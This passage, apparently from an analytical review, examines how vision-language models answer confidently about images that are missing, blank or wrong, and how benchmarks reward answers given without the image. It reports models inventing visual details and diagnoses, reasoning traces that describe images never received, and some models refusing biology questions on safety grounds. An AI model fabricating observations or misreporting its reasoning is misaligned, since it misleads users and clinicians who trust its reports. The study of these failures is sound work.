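Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, ran a larger test on more recent models. They wrote 1,116 questions about laboratory images in chemistry, biology and materials science, and removed or revised any that could be answered from the text alone. They sent the questions, without the images, to 28 models. The models said the image was missing and withheld an answer in only 2,888 of the 31,248 replies (9.2%). The table gives the rates for 12 of the models.

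| Model | Withheld an answer because the image was missing |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% |

The top three models accounted for 57% of withheld answers. The other 25 together withheld an answer 4.4% of the time. OpenAI's models improved sharply between GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but Google's newest model in the test did no better than its predecessors. Skill with images doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 4 Argon was the most accurate of the 28 models when it had the images and GPT-6 Astra came second.

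The remaining 90.8% is not a mirage rate, because Han and colleagues counted a guess with a warning about the missing image as an attempted answer, and Asadi and colleagues would not have counted it as a mirage. Han and colleagues' prompt also asked for an answer, which discourages abstention. The Claude models sometimes refused biology questions on safety grounds, and those refusals don't count as noticing a missing image. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the 1,116 questions when it had the images. If it refused equally often without them, it withheld an answer because of the missing image in about 5% of the replies that weren't safety refusals, which is still very low.

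A model may do much better if the prompt gives it the option to say that the image is missing. In a control experiment, *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a test about visible flaws in AI-generated pictures, removed the images from 950 multiple-choice questions and added the option "no image was provided". GPT-5.4 chose that option every time, though it had rarely abstained on black images in the tests by Miah and colleagues. The extra option could explain the difference, or GPT-5.4 may find a missing image easier to notice than a black one. The two experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which explanation is right. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the extra option for only 32.1% of the questions.

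Whether a model refuses to answer can also depend on the type of question. In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), four open models were asked 1,300 questions about scenes they had not received, and three never explicitly refused. Gemma-4-31B refused all 300 questions about consistency and 293 of 300 about spatial relations, but only 21 of 700 counting questions. This may be because a counting question always has a plausible answer.

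### What the models made up

The answers that models invent in Phantom-0 are often oddly specific. When asked to estimate the size of a crowd with no image provided, Gemini-3-Pro replied that there were "ninety-eight" people, which gives the impression that it counted them. A person estimating from a real photograph would probably have said "about a hundred".

The same model transcribed a nonexistent handwritten note as "Remember to check the expiration date of the milk before drinking it." Gemini-2.5-Pro, running with little reasoning, answered the same question with "T.P.—I'm sorry, I'm just not strong enough." Nothing in the wording of either note would make a reader suspect it was invented.

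The two transcriptions of the note differ more than they would if both models had read the same piece of paper. Models also disagreed about a missing slide, which GPT-5 said showed kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 said showed heart tissue. When asked about an object in the sky, Gemini-3-Pro identified it as Mars, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the Moon and GPT-4.1 as Saturn. Gemini-3-Pro also gave conflicting answers about the language of a newspaper, answering Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, and both times it quoted text supposedly from the page.

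These disagreements also count against the more charitable explanation that the models recognized a question from their training data and recalled the picture that went with it. If they were recalling a common source, their answers should match. Asadi and colleagues conclude that the models generated the content, which seems right for these examples. Agreement would prove much less, since two models with similar training could both reply "normal chest X-ray" without being given an image, just because that is the most likely answer.

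In the *SalArt-VQA* control, Claude Opus 4.6 answered questions without the pictures after answering the same questions with them. Leaving aside one option, its answers without the pictures matched its earlier ones on 18.5% of the images, which is close to what random choice would give. On this test, its confident answers without an image were almost unrelated to the answers it gave with one.

### Serious diagnoses

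Asadi and colleagues also examined which diseases a model invents. Without supplying an image, they asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe one and give a final diagnosis for five subjects: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. They sent each request 200 times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random part of the model's word choice. Most of the diagnoses were diseases. The most common included melanoma, carcinoma and ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

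The researchers describe the invented diagnoses as biased towards pathology. That is fair for this model and this prompt, but the design favored such a result. Each request began with the false statement "number of image attachments: 1", imitating the information that software adds when a user attaches a file. The request then asked for a diagnosis and specified how to mark it in the reply. The model could have answered "normal", but a request for a diagnosis suggests that there is something to diagnose. The types of image may have added to the effect, since people who ask about a mole are often worried about melanoma, and laboratories often prepare tissue slides because a doctor suspects disease.

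"Normal" and "No diagnosis found" were among the most common single answers, and diseases dominated only when added together. "No diagnosis found" combines replies that pointed out the missing image with safety refusals and empty outputs, so the results don't show how often Gemini-3-Pro reported that the image was missing. Repeating one request 200 times gives a good picture of how one model responds to it, but can't show whether other models or requests would produce the same skew.

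Another experiment found the opposite skew in three models. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked 1,852 yes-or-no questions about whether particular findings were present on X-rays. "Yes" was correct for about 60%. Without the images, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5%, MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1% and Mistral-Small-4-119B to 1.6%. These models mostly answered as if the patient did not have the finding. But MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model that accepts only text, answered "yes" to 92.6%. The direction of the skew evidently depends on the model and on the form of the question. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the skew that Asadi and colleagues found to training images, which people tend to collect because they show something notable, but that explanation would also have to account for the "no" answers.

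An invented normal result may be more dangerous than an invented heart attack. In one Phantom-0 example, GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray, describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart and reporting no acute abnormality. A false alarm would probably lead a doctor to check the actual scan, but a normal report gives nobody a reason to check, so the failed upload could go unnoticed.

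### Reasoning traces and self-reports

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning trace may not be a record of how the model examined the picture, since models also produce such traces when there is no picture. Asadi and colleagues found that these traces often described an image that would support the chosen answer, without mentioning the clues in the question that the model may have used. They saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those written from real images.

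This is less surprising because a model generates its reasoning trace token by token, just like its answer. Once "Mars" is a likely answer, mentions of a reddish-orange color and a white polar cap are likely to follow, whether or not the input contains a picture. Gemini-3-Pro mentioned both. In a chemistry example, it invented a molecule and worked out its systematic name in four steps, including the three-dimensional arrangement of the atoms. A chemist could check each step against the naming rules without discovering that the drawing was missing.

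Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only language model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. Its explanations were comparable to the reference explanations in the dataset, and some were indistinguishable from them. A convincing account of an X-ray therefore doesn't prove that the writer had access to the image.

Models may still use the images they do receive. Changing the image can settle whether they do, but reading a trace can't. Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite. LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, changed none of its correct answers, because it answered "yes" whatever the image showed. Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B changed between 48% and 54% of theirs, so they clearly used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same.

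Asking a model whether it had enough information is only partly useful. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested ten models on partial input, such as an image without its text or the text without its image. When a model reported that its input was insufficient, it was usually right, but the models did this far too rarely. A reply of "I can't see an image" is therefore credible, but its absence is only weak evidence that the image arrived. With reasoning switched on, two small Gemma 4 models reported insufficient input more often when given only a film poster, but still not often enough.

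### What a missing image can reveal about blank and noisy ones

Removing the image tests whether a model detects that it is missing, but not how the model handles visual tokens that carry no useful content. A model could reliably detect a missing attachment and still misidentify random pixels as a scan.

Lotfinia and colleagues asked Gemma-4-26B 1,852 questions about findings. The model declined all of them when there was no image. When the researchers attached a picture of random noise, it declined 840 and answered "no" to the other 1,012. With a photograph of a cat, it declined 1,599, usually explaining that the image showed no chest. A hospital that had tested only for missing files would have judged the model safe, even though it answered more than half of the questions when given noise.

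The other models' answers also changed, although less visibly. Qwen3-VL-32B's "yes" answers fell from 30.5% without an image to zero with either the noise picture or the cat photograph, and MedGemma-1.5-4B's fell from 8.1% to zero. "No" is arguably a true answer to whether a cat photograph shows pneumonia, but a clinician would read it as a statement about the patient. The researchers used only one noise picture and one photograph, so other pictures might have given somewhat different figures.

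Blank and noisy images may have more in common with each other. In a side experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, one unmodified model answered at similar rates whether the image was black, white, gray or noise. This result comes from a single model, and the Gemma result is a reason not to extend it to missing images.

Some papers' labels don't distinguish a missing image from a blank one. The "no-image" condition in *Seeing without Looking* (2026) is a black image of fixed size, because some of the models don't accept input without an image. This workaround is sensible, but the results belong with those for black frames, not with those from Phantom-0.

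## Benchmark scores obtained without images

When models invent answers about a missing image, they often contradict each other, so many of the answers must be wrong. But on standard benchmarks, models without images get a large share of the questions right. Some readers have concluded that the models don't really use images, while others attribute the scores to flaws in the benchmarks. The scores alone can't settle this, partly because random guessing accounts for more of the correct answers than it first appears to.

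### How a model gets the answer without the picture

Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, distinguish two ways a model can answer correctly without visual input. It can use general knowledge, for example estimating a refrigerator's height because it has learned how tall refrigerators usually are. It can also rely on patterns in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about indoor scenes, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of 64 cases, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of 42.

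Badly written wrong options in multiple-choice questions can also give away the right answer. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025) found this while building *MicroVQA*, a benchmark of 1,042 questions about microscope images. Biologists spent 30 to 40 minutes writing each original question, and a language model converted the questions to multiple choice. GPT-4o then scored 93% without the images. It could rule out many of the wrong options because they were too vague or conflicted with basic biology.

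The researchers responded with a system called RefineBot. One language model answers a question and explains its strategy, another rewrites the question and the wrong options so that the strategy no longer works, and a checker confirms that the meaning hasn't changed. The rewriting cut GPT-4o's score from 80% to 47%.

Brown and colleagues separate general knowledge from patterns in a benchmark by dividing its questions into five parts. They train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four parts, test it on the fifth, and rotate until the model has answered every question. Any gain over the untrained model must come from patterns in the questions. The gain was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench and 13.1 on CV-Bench. Training produced no gain on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions with images, but GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images.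 Success on MMMU therefore seems to come mostly from what models already know. *MMGist* (2026) found similar accuracy without images on MMMU (51.2%) and higher accuracy on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams (66.7%).

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues express image-free performance as a mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

When the images were missing, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are general (MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME) and three are medical or biological (VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM). The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

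Despite its name, the mirage score counts correct answers, not mirages. The prompts required an answer, so a model that reported that the image was missing would have lost the point.

The score also makes no allowance for luck, which matters most on yes-or-no tests. The version of VQA-RAD that Asadi and colleagues used consists of 430 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Suppose a model gets 75% on such a test with the images. Someone flipping a coin would get 50%, so the coin's mirage score relative to that model would be:

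50% / 75% = 67%

On a test with five options per question, random guessing gets 20%, and the same calculation gives 27%. Mirage scores are therefore not comparable between tests with different numbers of options. A fairer measure subtracts chance from both accuracies:

share of above-chance accuracy kept = (accuracy without images − chance) / (accuracy with images − chance)

Asadi and colleagues give enough detail to calculate this for three models on three benchmarks. Burgess and colleagues put chance accuracy on MicroVQA at 22%. It is 20% on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four.

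| Benchmark and model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
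| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

Even after the correction for chance, the models kept between a fifth and two thirds of their accuracy without images, so chance doesn't fully explain their scores. The MMMU-Pro figures are notable because its makers had already removed questions that earlier text-only models could answer.

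The table is hard to reconcile with two of the paper's general claims. Asadi and colleagues write that in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the additional accuracy from images. That would put every mirage score above 50%, but two of Gemini-3-Pro's scores are lower. MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM also don't look more susceptible than MMMU-Pro, since all three benchmarks average about 63%. Even if Claude Opus 4.5, which the table omits, had kept all of its accuracy without images, the averages for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM would be only 72% and 73%. The 99% must belong to another benchmark, most likely VQA-RAD, where guesses are most often right. The counts behind the table may come from different runs than the published mirage scores. That could explain the conflict, but it would also mean that the scores vary considerably between setups.

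### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The small text-only model that wrote convincing explanations of X-rays also gave accurate answers. Asadi and colleagues built it by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On a held-out test set, it outscored all the frontier multimodal models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. Qwen2.5 is unlikely to have memorized the test questions, because it came out about nine months before ReXVQA.

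The way the benchmark was made better explains the scores obtained without images. For *ReXVQA*, Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o convert radiologists' written reports into four-option questions. GPT-4o never received the X-rays, and it wrote the training and test questions in the same way. A model trained on 100,000 of the training questions can learn which findings are common and what GPT-4o's correct options tend to look like.

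The comparison with radiologists is less impressive than it sounds, because the radiologists were three residents, who are doctors still in training. On a sample of 200 cases, they scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%, so a score of about 81% beats their average by ten points. Unlike the model, they also hadn't practiced on 100,000 questions by the same author.

Pal and colleagues had compared the same three readers with MedGemma, a medical model that did receive the X-rays. MedGemma scored 83.8% on the sample, which they described as the first time AI had consistently surpassed expert humans at interpreting chest X-rays. The text-only model's result undermines that claim, because it shows that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require any ability to read an X-ray. But it doesn't show that MedGemma ignored the X-rays, since one model's performance without images can't reveal how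 another model uses them.

Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions generated from VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on the benchmark rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning did not require video.

### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

B-Clean is Asadi and colleagues' method for making existing benchmarks fairer. It has four steps:

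1. Run every model in the comparison on the full benchmark without images, and record which questions each one gets right.
2. Remove every question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then remove any further questions that it gets right.
4. Test all the models on the remaining questions, with the images.

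The researchers applied it to three benchmarks with GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro, skipping the optional step. The last three columns show accuracy with images before and after cleaning.

| Benchmark | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 1,042 | 240 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 2,000 | 514 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
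| MMMU-Pro | 1,730 | 428 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

B-Clean removed about three quarters of each benchmark. It's tempting to conclude that three quarters of the questions give away their answers, but the procedure would remove many questions even if none did. Suppose three models guess independently and at random on five-option questions. Each has a 0.8 chance of getting a given question wrong, and the question survives only if all three do. The share removed is:

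1 − 0.8³ = 49%

With four options, the figure is 58%. It also grows with the number of models, and ten random guessers would remove 89% of the questions in a five-option benchmark.

The overlap between the models' correct answers is more informative. If only some questions gave away their answers, all three models should tend to get the same questions right, and B-Clean would remove fewer questions in total. On MicroVQA, B-Clean removed 77% of the questions. Given each model's accuracy without images, it would have removed 79% if the models' successes were fully independent, so there was hardly any extra overlap. One explanation is that most MicroVQA questions let a model rule out an option or two, after which it has to guess. On MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, B-Clean removed 74% and 75%, compared with the 82% and 85% expected if successes were independent. Those benchmarks probably do contain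 some questions that are easy for all three models without the image.

B-Clean also discards questions on which the image clearly helped. On the full MicroVQA benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro answered about 717 questions correctly with images, and B-Clean removed about 661 of them. Without images, the model had answered only 335 of the 802 removed questions correctly, so it got at least 326 right only when it had the image. Guessing again on the questions it had missed would account for only about 100 of these. B-Clean removed these questions because another model had answered them correctly without the image.

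The changes in ranking could easily be due to chance. Asadi and colleagues note that the order of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks. Both times, second and third place swapped, and the gap between them after cleaning was no more than two points, with about 500 questions left. Gemini-3-Pro came first throughout.

### Why cleaned MicroVQA scores are close to chance

The cleaned MicroVQA scores of 15% to 23% in the table can't support the interpretation in the University of Virginia lesson plan, which cites them as evidence that the "real" visual understanding captured by benchmarks is a fraction of what the scores suggest.

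Random guessing on MicroVQA scores 22% on average. On a sample of 240 questions, a guesser would usually score between 17% and 27%, so both Gemini models are within that range and GPT-5.1, at 15.4%, is slightly below it. A model would have to favor wrong options to do worse than chance, since one with no visual ability would still be expected to score 22% by guessing.

The selection procedure makes this likely. Every surviving question is one that all three models got wrong without the image. If a model tends to choose the same wrong options when it has the images, its score falls below chance. A model that ignored images and always repeated its earlier answer would score zero on the cleaned benchmark, however well it had done on the original. RefineBot may strengthen the effect, because it designed the wrong options so that language models would choose them.

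The remaining questions are probably also harder than average. Human biologists scored only 50.3% on the full benchmark, which Burgess and colleagues attribute to specialization in different subfields. Still, selection and difficulty may not fully explain such a steep fall in accuracy. With images, Gemini-3-Pro got about 82% of the removed questions right but only 23% of the remaining ones, and the drop was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Ambiguous questions or errors in the answer key could be concentrated among the 240 that remain. Expert review of those questions would be an easy way to check.

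Asadi and colleagues state that the cleaned accuracies can be used only to compare the models used in the cleaning, not as absolute measures. This is correct, but the MicroVQA scores are so close to chance that comparing them shows little.

Other filters are less sensitive to lucky guesses. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) classifies a question as answerable without the image, and removes it, only if models tested without the image average at least two thirds of the points on it. With three random guessers and five options, that rule would remove about 10% of the questions instead of 49%. The rule and a second filter for questions that every model gets right together removed 30% of 386,324 items from 43 benchmarks.

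Brown and colleagues removed 54% of the questions in VSI-Bench, targeting those with predictable answers, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. For the LLaVA-Video model they had trained on the benchmark's templates, the targeted removal widened the gap between scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random removal left it at 12.4. When they removed 100 questions from MMMU, the result was no different from random removal.

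Benchmarks can also keep their questions and correct for the prior. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 148,654 four-option questions about pathology slides. A text-only model scored 41% on it, compared with 25% for chance. The paper treats the excess as clinical knowledge that the questions will inevitably reward, and uses paired questions to cancel it out and isolate the slide's contribution.

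### Do the models look?

Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, took the Stanford results as evidence that current models don't understand images and aren't AGI. He added that jobs that depend on visual understanding, such as architect or film editor, probably won't be vulnerable until entirely new techniques arrive. *AI Can Pass Visual Tests With Its Eyes Closed* (2026), a commentary on the same results, argues instead that a high mirage score reveals a flaw in the benchmark, which can't distinguish a model that used the image from one that worked out the answer from the text.

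Asadi and colleagues' view is closer to the commentary's than to Marcus's. "We do not claim that models never use images," they write. Their own results support that caveat, since images raised accuracy by 17 to 40 points in the nine cases in the table above.

Tests with wrong images also suggest that models don't ignore the images they are sent. *EngIntervene* (2026), a benchmark of engineering questions, tested five models with the right images, with no images, and with images taken from other questions of the same type. Using the wrong images lowered performance by 4 to 20 points more than removing them did. If the models had been answering from the text alone, swapping the images would have made no difference.

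Not every model uses images on every task, however. LLaVA-Med-7B, which kept all of its correct answers when Lotfinia and colleagues swapped the X-rays, fits Marcus's description well. The benefit of having the image also varies by subject, from 1.2 to 77.3 points of accuracy across the ten areas that Ahmed and colleagues tested. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) reports that removing the images sharply lowered scores on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* but left scores on questions from *JAMA* fairly stable. A good score on a benchmark like the *JAMA* set is therefore very weak evidence that a model can read a scan.

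The commentary also predicts that the problem will get worse as models learn more, because they will be able to answer more questions from memory. As evidence, it cites a higher mirage rate in GPT-5.1 than in GPT-4.1, but that rate counts confident descriptions, whether or not the answers are correct. Accuracy without images would be better evidence, and those results are mixed. Brown and colleagues found that it rose with language model size on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench. On all three benchmarks in the table, Gemini-3-Pro scored lower than the older Gemini-2.5-Pro without images and higher with them.

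Several benchmarks from 2026 include results obtained without images, so readers can see how much the benchmarks depend on their images. The ratios below are mirage scores and are not corrected for chance.

| Benchmark | Models | With images | Without images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Sixth Sense* | GPT-6 Astra | 53.6% | 6.6% | 12% |
| *Science Edge Evaluation* | 28 models, pooled | 35.5% | 21.0% | 59% |
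| *ScienceArena* | 12 models, average | 72.8% | 49.9% | 69% |

*ScienceArena* (2026) has the highest ratio, even though its questions were chosen because they depend on images. The test had only 12 questions, from science olympiads, and graders used a scoring rubric for the physics and chemistry answers, so a model could probably earn points for sound reasoning about a figure it didn't have. When the models received an accurate written description of each figure, they scored within about one point of their result with the image. Han and colleagues evidently missed some clues too when they screened for text-only answers, since their 28 models kept more than half of their accuracy without images.

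The low ratio for GPT-6 Astra comes from a test designed to be hard to pass by guessing. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Models answer in their own words and must meet every criterion to get credit. Without the images or videos, GPT-6 Astra passed only 4 of the 522 tasks on all three attempts. Its accuracy without them was 2.4% on still-image tasks and 11.7% on video tasks.

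A model can have a low mirage score without admitting that it can't see the image. In this test, the passes without images were mostly on questions with two possible answers, where GPT-6 Astra picked one and invented visual details to support it.

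## Experiments on how the request is worded

Mirage rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. Ahmed and colleagues added an instruction before or after each question, left the images unchanged, and checked whether Qwen2.5-VL-7B switched between answering and declining. It did so on about one input in five. Lightly rewording the questions themselves caused a switch on about one in ten. Random word choice can't explain these switches, because the model always picked the most probable token, but an inconsistent judge could account for some of them.

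### Telling the model that there is an image

Asadi and colleagues repeated their Phantom-0 test, in which no image is sent, with an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Evaluators often use instructions of this kind. The mirage rate rose in every model except one, even though the instruction might have helped the models detect that there was no such evidence.

Putting the false statement "Number of attachments: 1" before each question had a similar effect. Mirage rates rose dramatically in the developers' programming interfaces (APIs). The ordinary chat apps, which had produced fewer mirages without the statement, then produced them about as often as the APIs did.

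Asadi and colleagues take the difference between apps and APIs as a hint that the apps have guardrails. If so, the guardrails are probably instructions to the model, since a program that counted the attached files wouldn't be affected by a sentence in the prompt. The finding matters most for developers, because if their software adds such a sentence and the file is lost before it reaches the model, the model receives the same input as in this experiment.

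Ahmed and colleagues tried the same visual-evidence instruction on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using black and wrong images, and got the opposite result. They also tested an instruction to answer directly, without explanation, and to give only the letter for multiple-choice questions. The table shows the mirage rates counted by their image-aware judge on 500 questions, each asked with three invalid images.

| Input | No added instruction | "Visual evidence" instruction | Direct-answer instruction |
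|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 72.4% | 52.8% | 99.8% |
| In-domain wrong image | 37.2% | 29.8% | 85.2% |
| Out-of-domain wrong image | 24.6% | 11.0% | 84.8% |
| All invalid inputs | 44.7% | 31.2% | 89.9% |

Ahmed and colleagues write that a pilot version of this test neither reproduces nor refutes the earlier finding because the experiments differ too much. They used one small open model instead of several leading commercial ones, and they sent an image every time. I suspect the second difference matters most. A model told to rely on the visual evidence can report that a black picture is black, but if no picture arrived, the instruction only adds to the impression that there is one.

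### Telling the model that the image is missing

Asadi and colleagues also tested the effect of telling the model that there is no image. They gave GPT-5.1 the questions from MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro without the images, using two prompts. One was their usual benchmark prompt, written as though the images were there. In the other, they added that "the image has been removed for this question" and asked for a best guess with a written reason.

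GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects, better in 5 and equally well in 2. If the two prompts were equally good, the 28 subjects with a difference would split at least this unevenly by chance about once in 1,100 tries.

The researchers conclude that the model operates in two modes, though they acknowledge that this mechanism is an inference. In their account, the model reasons cautiously from the text of the question when it is asked to guess, but also exploits hidden patterns in the benchmark when it assumes that it has an image.

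The experiment can't establish it, because the added text changed several things at once:

- The word "guess" may have led the model to put in less effort. There is some evidence against this, since Asadi and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-5's medium and high reasoning settings on the datasets they checked. But a request to guess could reduce effort by more than that.
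- The model may have become more cautious and sometimes declined to choose an option, which would count as a wrong answer.
- A model that has to give a reason may prefer an option it can defend in words to one that merely seems familiar. On a test with predictable answers, the familiar option is often right.
- The prompt contradicted itself. For MedXpertQA-MM, it asked for an answer based on the provided image and then stated that the image had been removed.

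A better test would change one thing at a time. One prompt could mention the missing image without asking for a guess, and another could ask for a guess without mentioning the image. The test would also need more models, since the comparison includes only GPT-5.1.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Whatever the mechanism, this method misses some questions that GPT-5.1, at least, gets right when it isn't told the image is missing.

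By contrast, Gemini-3-Pro answered more questions correctly without images, on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, when the prompt began by naming the source dataset. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the models have learned the structure of these datasets, partly from test questions that leaked into their training data. That is plausible, but a model could also infer from the name that the questions come from a hard multiple-choice exam, which could help even if it had never encountered them. Naming a different benchmark of the same kind would help separate the two explanations.

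All six benchmark prompts behind the mirage scores in the previous section also name the dataset, so the accuracies without images include any advantage the name gives. The effect on the scores is unclear because the researchers used the same prompts with the images, and the name may have helped there too.

### Asking for only the answer

With the direct-answer instruction, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave a mirage on 499 of the 500 black images. As in the tests by Miah and colleagues, these can't all have been letter-only replies, because about half of the questions weren't multiple choice.

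The largest rise was on out-of-domain wrong images, from 24.6% to 84.8%. Without the instruction to answer directly, the model usually pointed out the mismatch or described what the picture did show. With it, the model may still have detected the mismatch but not reported it, because the instruction ruled out any explanation. Or it may have needed to write about the picture to detect the problem, as some weaker models did in Wang and Nalisnick's tests. A short code for "wrong image" might be enough in the first case, but in the second the model needs room to describe the picture before it answers.

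The size of the effect also depends on how a judge treats very short replies. In a pilot with 100 questions, the rate rose from 46% to 92% with the usual judge, GPT-5.5. With GPT-4o mini applying the same criteria to the same replies, it rose from 50% to 71%, with no rise on black images. It's debatable whether a bare "B" counts as a mirage, but either way the reply doesn't warn the user that the picture was black.

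Ahmed and colleagues conclude that a model whose rate varies this much has "no stable disposition toward evidence". That seems fair for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the variation is a good reason not to compare mirage rates from studies that used different prompts.

### Giving the model permission to decline

Wang and Nalisnick found that one sentence permitting the answer "unknown" made models reject many noisy photographs. Ahmed and colleagues tested two prompts with a similar purpose on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One told the model to abstain when the image didn't support an answer, and the other required it to decide whether the image supported the question before answering. The accuracy figures here come from a more lenient grader than the one used for the earlier table of ten models.

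| Prompt | Mirage rate on invalid inputs | False abstention | Accuracy with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 44.7% | 1.6% | 55.2% |
| Abstention instruction | 7.0% | 38.0% | 41.0% |
| Support question first | 0.8% | 71.4% | 24.2% |

Both prompts nearly eliminated mirages, but they also made the model reject many questions that came with the right image. With the support question first, it rejected 357 of the 500 such questions.

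The false abstention rate makes the loss look somewhat worse than it was. With the abstention instruction, the model declined 182 more of the 500 valid questions but gave only 71 fewer correct answers, so most of the extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers. For the support question, there were 349 more refusals and 155 fewer correct answers.

Whether the abstention instruction is worth using depends on how common bad images are and how much harm a mirage does. Suppose a share *p* of inputs is invalid, in the same mix as in the test, and one mirage is as bad as *c* false abstentions. The instruction removes 37.7 points of mirages and adds 36.4 points of false abstention, so it pays off when:

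c × 37.7 × p > 36.4 × (1 − p)

If the two errors are equally bad (*c* = 1), about half of all images would have to be invalid for the instruction to help overall. If a mirage is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 5%. A hospital might therefore use the instruction, but it would do more harm than good in an app that describes holiday photographs.

These figures come from one model, and others may err in the opposite direction. Asking a model to check the image first only helps if it checks accurately. Miah and colleagues had their 14 models label each image as related, unrelated or blank before answering. The more capable models corrected some of their mistakes this way, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B assigned the right label 88.7% of the time. The weaker models labeled most inputs as related and answered as before, whereas Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected most of the valid images when given Ahmed and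 colleagues' support question.

### Forceful requests

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether pressure from the user makes models more likely to invent details. They generated 600 pictures, each with a detail missing or unreadable, such as a badge with a blurred name or a clock without hands. They asked three small open models about that detail at five levels of insistence. People judged whether each reply invented the missing detail, and GPT-4o mini rated how specific and confident the invention was.

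One of their examples shows a clock whose time can't be read. These are four of the five wordings, with the replies:

| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| "Is the time clearly visible in this image? Answer Yes or No." | No. |
| "Please attempt to transcribe the time printed on the clock or watch." | The time isn't clearly visible, and it is difficult to determine. |
| "Accurately transcribe the time printed on the clock or watch shown in the image." | About 10:10, with the minute hand pointing at the 2. |
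| "You are required to provide the transcription of the time..." | About 10:10, a time often used in advertisements for clocks and watches. |

The picture is the same in every row. The second wording includes the word "attempt", which allows for failure, and the reply was that the attempt had failed. When the third wording called for accuracy, the model invented a time. The last reply includes the likely source of the invention. Advertisers tend to set clocks to 10:10, and a model trained on many such pictures will have learned to expect that time. The same reply also places the minute hand straight up, where it would be on the hour. At the fifth level, which forbade refusal, the answer changed to 9:07.

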